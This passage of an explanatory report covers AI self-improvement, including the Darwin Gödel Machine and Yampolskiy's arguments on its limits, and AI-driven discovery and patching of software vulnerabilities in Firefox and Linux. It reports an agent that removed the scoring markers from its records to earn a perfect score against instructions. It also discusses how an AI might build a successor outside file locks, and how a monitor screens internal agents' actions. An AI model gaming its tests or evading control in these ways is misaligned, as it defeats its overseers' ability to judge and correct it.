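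The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source projects, rose from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. One useful change let the agent replace a single passage instead of a whole file. Another had it make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best.

A human-designed agent using the same model scored 51% on the same tasks, so the rewriting roughly matched human work. Much of the gain didn't depend on the agent getting better at editing itself. When Zhang and colleagues used the original agent to make every change, the score still reached 39%, which accounts for 19 of the 30 points gained.

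How much the new tools helped depended on the model and the test. With the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the rewritten agent scored 59.5%. But on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, tools the system had developed for OpenAI's o3-mini raised the scores of both Claude models by only about one percentage point. Such tools may also matter less as models improve. Zhang and colleagues note that newer models do well on current tests with simpler tools.

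In another experiment, the agent had to stop its model from falsely claiming to have used tools. The scoring program detected these claims by looking for special markers. One version earned a perfect score by removing the markers from its records, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The agent cheated this way more often when it could see the scoring code. The agents couldn't change the process that chose which versions to keep, so a person still controlled what counted as an improvement.

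More recent agents change themselves during a task, without waiting for a test between changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of this research, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools as it works.

### Speeding up training code

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

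Comparing the two models is informative because both started from the same kind of task. But the number 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The company has presumably already fixed most of the easy inefficiencies in the code that trains Claude.

A speed-up also applies only to the part of the work that it affects. Suppose that half the time needed to develop a model goes on running code, and the rest on work that stays at its old pace, such as deciding what to try and reviewing the results. Making the code 52 times as fast would speed up the whole project by a factor of only

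$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/52} \approx 1.96$$

Even infinitely fast code would only double the pace.

Making training faster is also different from making it produce a better model. In April 2026, Anthropic had agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They had to close the gap between the weaker model's own performance and that of the stronger model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. An agent that tests its ideas on small models may therefore need expensive trials on large ones to learn which still work.

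### What Anthropic's code figures measure

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing put Claude's share of contributions in September at more than 90%, Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The increase may partly reflect a different way of counting. The May figure covered only lines merged into production, and Anthropic's leaders already estimated 90% or more when they included scripts and experiments.

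Neither figure measures how much of its own system Claude can rewrite. A company's code includes billing pages and internal tools as well as software for training models. Code also counts as Claude's even if an engineer chose the task and rejected three attempts before approving the fourth. The weights aren't counted, because they come from training and aren't written as code.

The amount of code is an equally poor guide to progress. According to the filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Although the two comparisons cover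 different periods, code output grew far more than the pace of development.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for measuring this, and that using AI to judge AI's work carries its own risk.

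METR's review is useful because so little of this evidence comes from outsiders. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Anthropic removed a lot from METR's public report, which makes the report harder to check. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

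### Yampolskiy's limits

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) uses "recursive self-improvement" for a system that improves itself and also gets better at doing so. He contrasts this with a program that makes other programs faster and then works on its own code. The first attempt might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain.

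His most practical objection is that improvement is hard to judge. If one version of a system is better at chess and another at poker, it isn't obvious which to keep, and a system would also need tests for abilities beyond its own. This is a serious problem when changing weights, because training that improves coding might damage an ability that nobody tested. Changes to training code are easier to judge, because measuring the code's speed and running some correctness checks is enough, even for a solution that nobody would have thought of.

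Yampolskiy also worries that small bugs will build up over many rewrites until the system can no longer judge its own changes. That could happen, since Bun's tests missed 19 regressions in a single rewrite. But the team found and fixed them, and a self-editing system could also correct its old mistakes if its tests stayed sound.

He is less convincing when he argues that a system may be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. A compiler can translate its own source code one piece at a time without a complete model of itself. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine likewise improved its editing tool without any information about its weights.

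Yampolskiy sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a problem but can rewrite itself into one that can. The rewriting could then count as the first step of a solution, so the original program could solve the problem, which is a contradiction. The argument works only if "can solve" means "can solve eventually, by any route". In that sense, the original Darwin Gödel Machine agent could already solve everything its descendants solved, but in practice it solved 20% of the tasks and its best descendant solved 50%.

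A proof by Matt Mahoney, which Yampolskiy cites, limits how much information a program can gain by rewriting itself. If a program rewrites itself repeatedly without outside information, anyone with the first version could recreate version $n$ by running the process $n$ times. A complete description of version $n$ therefore needs only the first version and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. After a million rewrites, the program could contain only about 20 bits of information that weren't in the original.

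Like Benthall's argument, this limits what a program can learn about the world by itself, but not how useful it can become. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, yet a program that starts with only the rules can become far stronger than any human by playing against itself. Self-editing agents also receive outside information, such as the test results in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The remaining limit Yampolskiy describes is physical, since any computer has a maximum speed and memory, but he accepts that current machines are far below it.

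### Could an AI write a successor instead?

An AI that can't change its own weights might build another system to replace it. Yampolskiy describes a system with enough scientific skill to "engineer and test its own replacement". Omohundro gives a similar example, in which an AI builds a second system to do a forbidden computation. The successor wouldn't have to share any code with the original, so locking the original's files wouldn't prevent the AI from building it.

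That works well when the successor is a new set of tools around the same model. Every version of the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine was this kind of successor. Creating one requires only permission to save and run a program, and continued access to the model.

New weights are much harder to produce. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training text. For a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, that comes to

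$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

If the accounting firm's server could do 10 trillion operations a second, it would need about 19,000 years to finish the training. Ten thousand AI chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 17 days. An agent with root access to the server could write perfect training code and still have no practical way to run it. It could reduce the computation needed by starting from an open-weight model and training it a little further, but the result would depend heavily on what that model could already do.

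The agent would also need training data. It could generate some itself, and according to the filing that Rai describes, Claude already helps produce Anthropic's training data. But a successor that only imitated the agent's answers would tend to repeat its mistakes. To train a better successor, the agent would need to select answers with an outside check, such as a test suite or proof checker, but many abilities have no check that reliable.

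Permission would be hard to get outside an AI company, because the owner of ten thousand chips would probably notice if they were busy for 17 days. Inside one, agents already work close to the necessary machines. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's busiest internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A monitor checks each of their actions before it takes effect. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 20,000, though that figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions it missed.

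## Will repairing and replacing vulnerable software leave less that an AI can change?

An agent that lacks permission to change a system needs a vulnerability to do it, so each fix leaves it one fewer way in. AI has made finding and fixing flaws much quicker. Firefox 150, which Mozilla released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found. But in November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more in the same browser, all of high severity, so it isn't obvious that the flaws are running out.

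### Two views of where this leads

Repairs could leave less for an AI to change, because a program has a limited amount of code and therefore a limited number of flaws. Fixing a flaw removes it for every attacker. Developers can also look for flaws before attackers do, because they have the code before they release it, and they can use the same AI models to write the fixes.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues this from experience. Firefox has too much code for people to check completely, and an attacker could spend months of expert work finding one bug that automatic tools had missed. Mozilla couldn't make attacks impossible, so it aimed to make them expensive. Its engineers now say they have found no kind of vulnerability that people can find but Mythos Preview can't. If so, defenders can cheaply find the flaws that used to take attackers months to find. The claim was probably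 a little too strong, since Mythos missed the Linux flaw Bad Epoll, which a person found by hand.

The opposing view is that finding a flaw doesn't protect a machine until the fix is running on it. People still have to review each report and install each patch, and they can't do either as fast as models find flaws. New code, including fixes, also brings new flaws, and many devices never receive updates.

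A simple calculation shows how both views could describe the same program. Suppose the program has $S$ flaws, developers remove a proportion $r$ of them each month, and new code adds $a$ more. The number stops changing when removals equal additions:

$$rS = a, \quad \text{so} \quad S = \frac{a}{r}$$

If a program gains 20 new flaws a month and developers remove 10% of its flaws each month, it settles at 200 flaws. If AI raises the proportion removed to 50%, it settles at 40. But if AI also helps the developers write five times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, the program gains 100 new flaws a month and settles at 200 again. The number of flaws stays finite but never reaches zero. The calculation describes only the newest version, and many people run an older one.

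### Finding a flaw and confirming it

AI has sped up discovery more than any other stage. The US research agency DARPA ran an early test of this, the AI Cyber Challenge, for which teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. They found 54 of these flaws and patched 43, in 45 minutes on average.

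Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the number of planted flaws at 70, which makes the success rates 77% and 61%. DARPA reported 86% and 68%, apparently because it divided by 63, the number of challenges. By DARPA's count, the rates in the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%. Each completed task cost about $152.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. According to CyberScoop, they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. Six is a small sample, but the result matters because the Linux kernel is written mainly in C.

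The competition didn't immediately give maintainers a useful tool. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, report that all seven systems were largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. After moving the winning system to a new framework, they used it to find 10 previously unknown bugs, three of high severity, in eight open-source projects.

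General-purpose models soon made specialised systems less necessary. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to about 40 organisations, including the 12 members of Project Glasswing, its partnership for sharing information about security. Anthropic expected defenders to have a head start of 6 to 18 months before another company released a model with similar hacking ability. By early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had questioned that estimate because of GPT-5.5. Mozilla's 271 fixes show how much early access can achieve, although Mozilla describes them as part of its own collaboration with Anthropic, not a result of Glasswing.

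Once a model reports a flaw, somebody has to triage it, which means checking whether it is real, how serious it is and whether anyone has already reported it. At first, AI made triage harder. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), AI-generated reports often looked plausible but were wrong, and a false report took seconds to write and much longer to refute. Within a few months, better models and better ways of filtering their output had made the reports valuable. One of the real bugs had been in Firefox for 15 years and another for 20.

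Linux maintainers had a different problem during work on version 7.1. In *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports*, Kundu quotes Torvalds complaining about "enormous duplication", as different people used the same tools to find the same bugs. The duplicates wasted the maintainers' time, but they are also mildly encouraging, because people would rarely find the same flaws if the supply were almost endless.

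OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes an effort by OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits to do triage for maintainers. In the first round, engineers and models examined 19 open-source projects, found hundreds of security issues and had dozens of patches accepted by June. Many other findings were still going through disclosure. An engineer checked every finding before a maintainer saw it, because the models still produced many false positives. That is a lot of skilled work for 19 projects, and most projects have few people to spare. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites a Linux Foundation and Harvard study of widely used open-source projects, which found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year.

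### Writing and releasing the patch

Models can also draft a patch quickly, but the patch can introduce a new bug. On 24 November 2026, Linus Torvalds received a late set of changes to ext4, the part of Linux that organises files on a disk. It added 41,197 lines, and AI had generated most of the bug fixes. According to Linux Stans' *Why Linus Torvalds Is Furious About an AI-Heavy Linux Pull* (2026), he replied that people and AI both still add bugs when they fix things. He argued that a bug unnoticed for years is usually subtle, so fixing it means changing code that is easy to get wrong. He still accepted the changes. About nine tenths of the changed lines were tests, which should help to catch such mistakes.

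The number of changes to Linux has grown quickly. After each release, Torvalds spends two weeks accepting new work for the next one. *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements* (Larabel, 2026) quotes him as saying that this period brought almost 20,000 changes for version 7.4, compared with a more usual 15,000 or so, and that AI was probably the main reason. *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (TechRadar, 2026) reported in August that AI tools were reviewing the existing code while people still wrote and submitted the fixes.

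Torvalds's hopeful remark that fixes were arriving faster than new reports applied only to BPF, a component that lets people run small programs inside the kernel. He was passing on a claim from BPF's maintainer, Alexei Starovoitov, when he made the remark on 8 November. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* quotes Torvalds as saying that most other areas "haven't reached that point yet".

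BPF may be ahead for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* notes that AI had been reviewing proposed changes to BPF for some time, so it could catch bugs before anyone had to report them. Many BPF fixes also come with a test that would detect the same bug if it returned. Torvalds gave no counts, so his remark doesn't show how large the backlog is or how quickly it is shrinking.

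### Why installation takes so long

A patch doesn't protect the accounting firm until somebody installs it on the server, and installing a new kernel usually requires a restart. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H, a US health research agency, says that healthcare organisations take an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. A hospital can't restart a scanner whenever it likes, and it may have to wait for the manufacturer to test the patch. If AI cuts the time needed to write a patch from a month to 45 minutes, the 491-day average falls by only about 6%.

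Attackers can use the delay, because a patch shows them where the flaw was. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compared disclosed flaws with those that attackers had used. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Exploitation rose too, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) and ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

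| Vulnerabilities that attackers exploited | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 127 | 141 |
| Average per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Total that Google rates high risk | 28 | 75 |

Most of the increase came from flaws that already had patches. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the researchers suggest attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what changed. In one case, an AI agent from Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were within a week. A company that took 60 days to install the patch would have been exposed for eight weeks after the first attacks.

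Still, as far as Google could tell, attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, so the doubling of disclosures is a poor measure of the danger to people. Attackers already had more flaws than they needed, and fixing thousands of them may not prevent many attacks if the most useful few remain unpatched on enough machines. The data also ends in August, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) notes that attackers used 22 zero-days in August, twice the year's monthly average, but one month is too little to establish a trend.

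Online services largely avoid the installation problem. When a cloud company fixes a flaw in its own service, every customer gets the fix at once. ITPro reports that such companies often fix flaws found by AI without publishing a record, so the public figures probably omit some of the fastest fixes.

At the other extreme, an old router or factory controller whose maker has stopped issuing updates keeps its flaws for as long as somebody uses it, and new flaws continue to become public. Such devices are hard to count because their makers have little reason to track how many are still running. Averages such as the 491 days presumably exclude them, because a vulnerability that nobody patches has no patching time.

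Even efforts to remove flaws can leave old devices vulnerable. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* says that Linux developers are dropping some old hardware drivers that attract many security reports but have very few users. The newest kernel has fewer flaws as a result, but anyone who still depends on that hardware may have to stay on an older kernel, with the flaws that later versions fix.

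### Do the 81 Firefox flaws count against a finite stock?

GPT-6 Cyber found the 81 flaws in Firefox after several generations of models had already searched it. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* adds that the model also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than Mozilla had believed. So many new findings suggest that the earlier searches were far from complete.

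But a program with a finite number of flaws can still produce this result. Suppose it has 700 flaws that are easy for an older model to find and 300 that the older model can't find at all. Each search finds 90% of the remaining easy flaws, and developers fix them. The first search finds 630, the second 63 and the third about 6. The flaws seem to be almost gone, although about 300 remain. A stronger model that can find half of the hard flaws then reports 150.

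The Firefox result is therefore evidence against inferring that few flaws are left when the current model stops finding them. It does little to show whether the total number of flaws is finite. Some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla added after its earlier searches, which couldn't have found them. Knowing when each flaw was introduced would help show how many older flaws remained after those searches.

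The Firefox counts don't show a clear trend either. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, and Mythos Preview led to 271 two releases later. The count of 81 includes only high-severity flaws, while Mozilla's earlier totals weren't limited by severity. The amount spent on each search probably differed too.

Overlap between independent searches is more informative. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in the payroll program, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the flaws, the total is about

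$$\frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

Together, the teams found 46 different flaws, so about four are left. If the teams had found only six flaws in common, the same calculation would give a total of 200, with 136 still undiscovered. The estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the same easy flaws.

OpenAI found a Firefox flaw with GPT-5.5, and Mozilla patched it two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. OpenAI says the patch led five of the six entries that planned to attack Firefox to withdraw. If those five relied on the same flaw, usable ways into Firefox were scarce at the time, at least for people using the tools of early 2026. In the Linux run, others had apparently already found more than a third of the flaws OpenAI reported, which also suggests a limited supply.

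### Replacing the language as well as the flaw

Developers can also introduce fewer new flaws by using a memory-safe language, such as Rust or Java, which prevents most memory mistakes. In ordinary Rust, the memory mistake in `make_pile`, the earlier example in C, would stop the program with an error. An attacker might still be able to use this mistake to crash the program, but not to take control of it.

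In 2024 Google reported that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%. The company achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, and left most of the old C and C++ in place. This reduced $a$ in the earlier calculation, the number of flaws that new code adds, while ordinary repairs gradually reduced the number in the old code.

Linux developers have gone further with Binder, which Android apps use to communicate with one another and with the system. According to TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026), they removed the C version, about 11,470 lines, from Linux 7.4, leaving only the one Google wrote in Rust. Android apps work with the Rust version unchanged. Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman expects it to run on "a few billion devices". A phone that no longer gets updates will keep whichever version it has.

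Mozilla said in April that it couldn't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ code. Bun's 11-day port, which Sumner merged the following month, makes such a rewrite seem more feasible. But Firefox is much larger than Bun, and a rewrite that removes memory errors can introduce other errors, as Bun's did.

DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) began in 2024 and aims to automate the translation while producing the kind of code that a skilled Rust programmer would write. That is much harder than producing Rust that compiles, and DepTrans showed that even getting a whole project to compile can be difficult. A tool can translate C almost literally by marking most of the result "unsafe", but the new program would then have little of the protection that justified the translation.

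Good Rust code can still have vulnerabilities. Some kernel code has to be marked unsafe because it controls hardware directly, and a mistake there can corrupt memory. The Rust compiler also doesn't check whether a program's rules are right, so it will accept the payroll program even if it lets employees approve their own pay rises. Caliptra's developers wrote its firmware largely in Rust, and it still had the flaw that Claude found. Rust also doesn't correct badly set permissions.

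### What would show that the flaws are running out?

The best evidence that repairs are leaving less for an AI to change would be each stronger model finding fewer serious flaws in code that hadn't changed since the last search. The flaws found should also be increasingly recent. OpenAI reported five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and Chrome's developers fixed three of them within days of introducing them. If nearly all new findings were that recent, most of the old flaws would probably be gone. The seL4 kernel shows that a small program can have almost no flaws, at least in the code and configurations that its proofs cover.

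The opposing view would be stronger if new models kept finding as many old flaws as before even as they became more capable, or if investigators traced a growing share of new flaws to recent fixes. It would also be stronger if patches took longer to install, or if attacks on flaws that already had patches kept increasing.

Both views could also prove right, for different machines. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*, OpenAI expects that within a few years the best models will probably be able to find whatever vulnerabilities a project has, and that weaker models may be able to write exploits once those vulnerabilities are disclosed. A browser that updates itself overnight would then become very hard to break into. But a hospital scanner two years behind on its patches would become easier to attack, because it would still have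 every flaw that defenders had found and published in those two years.
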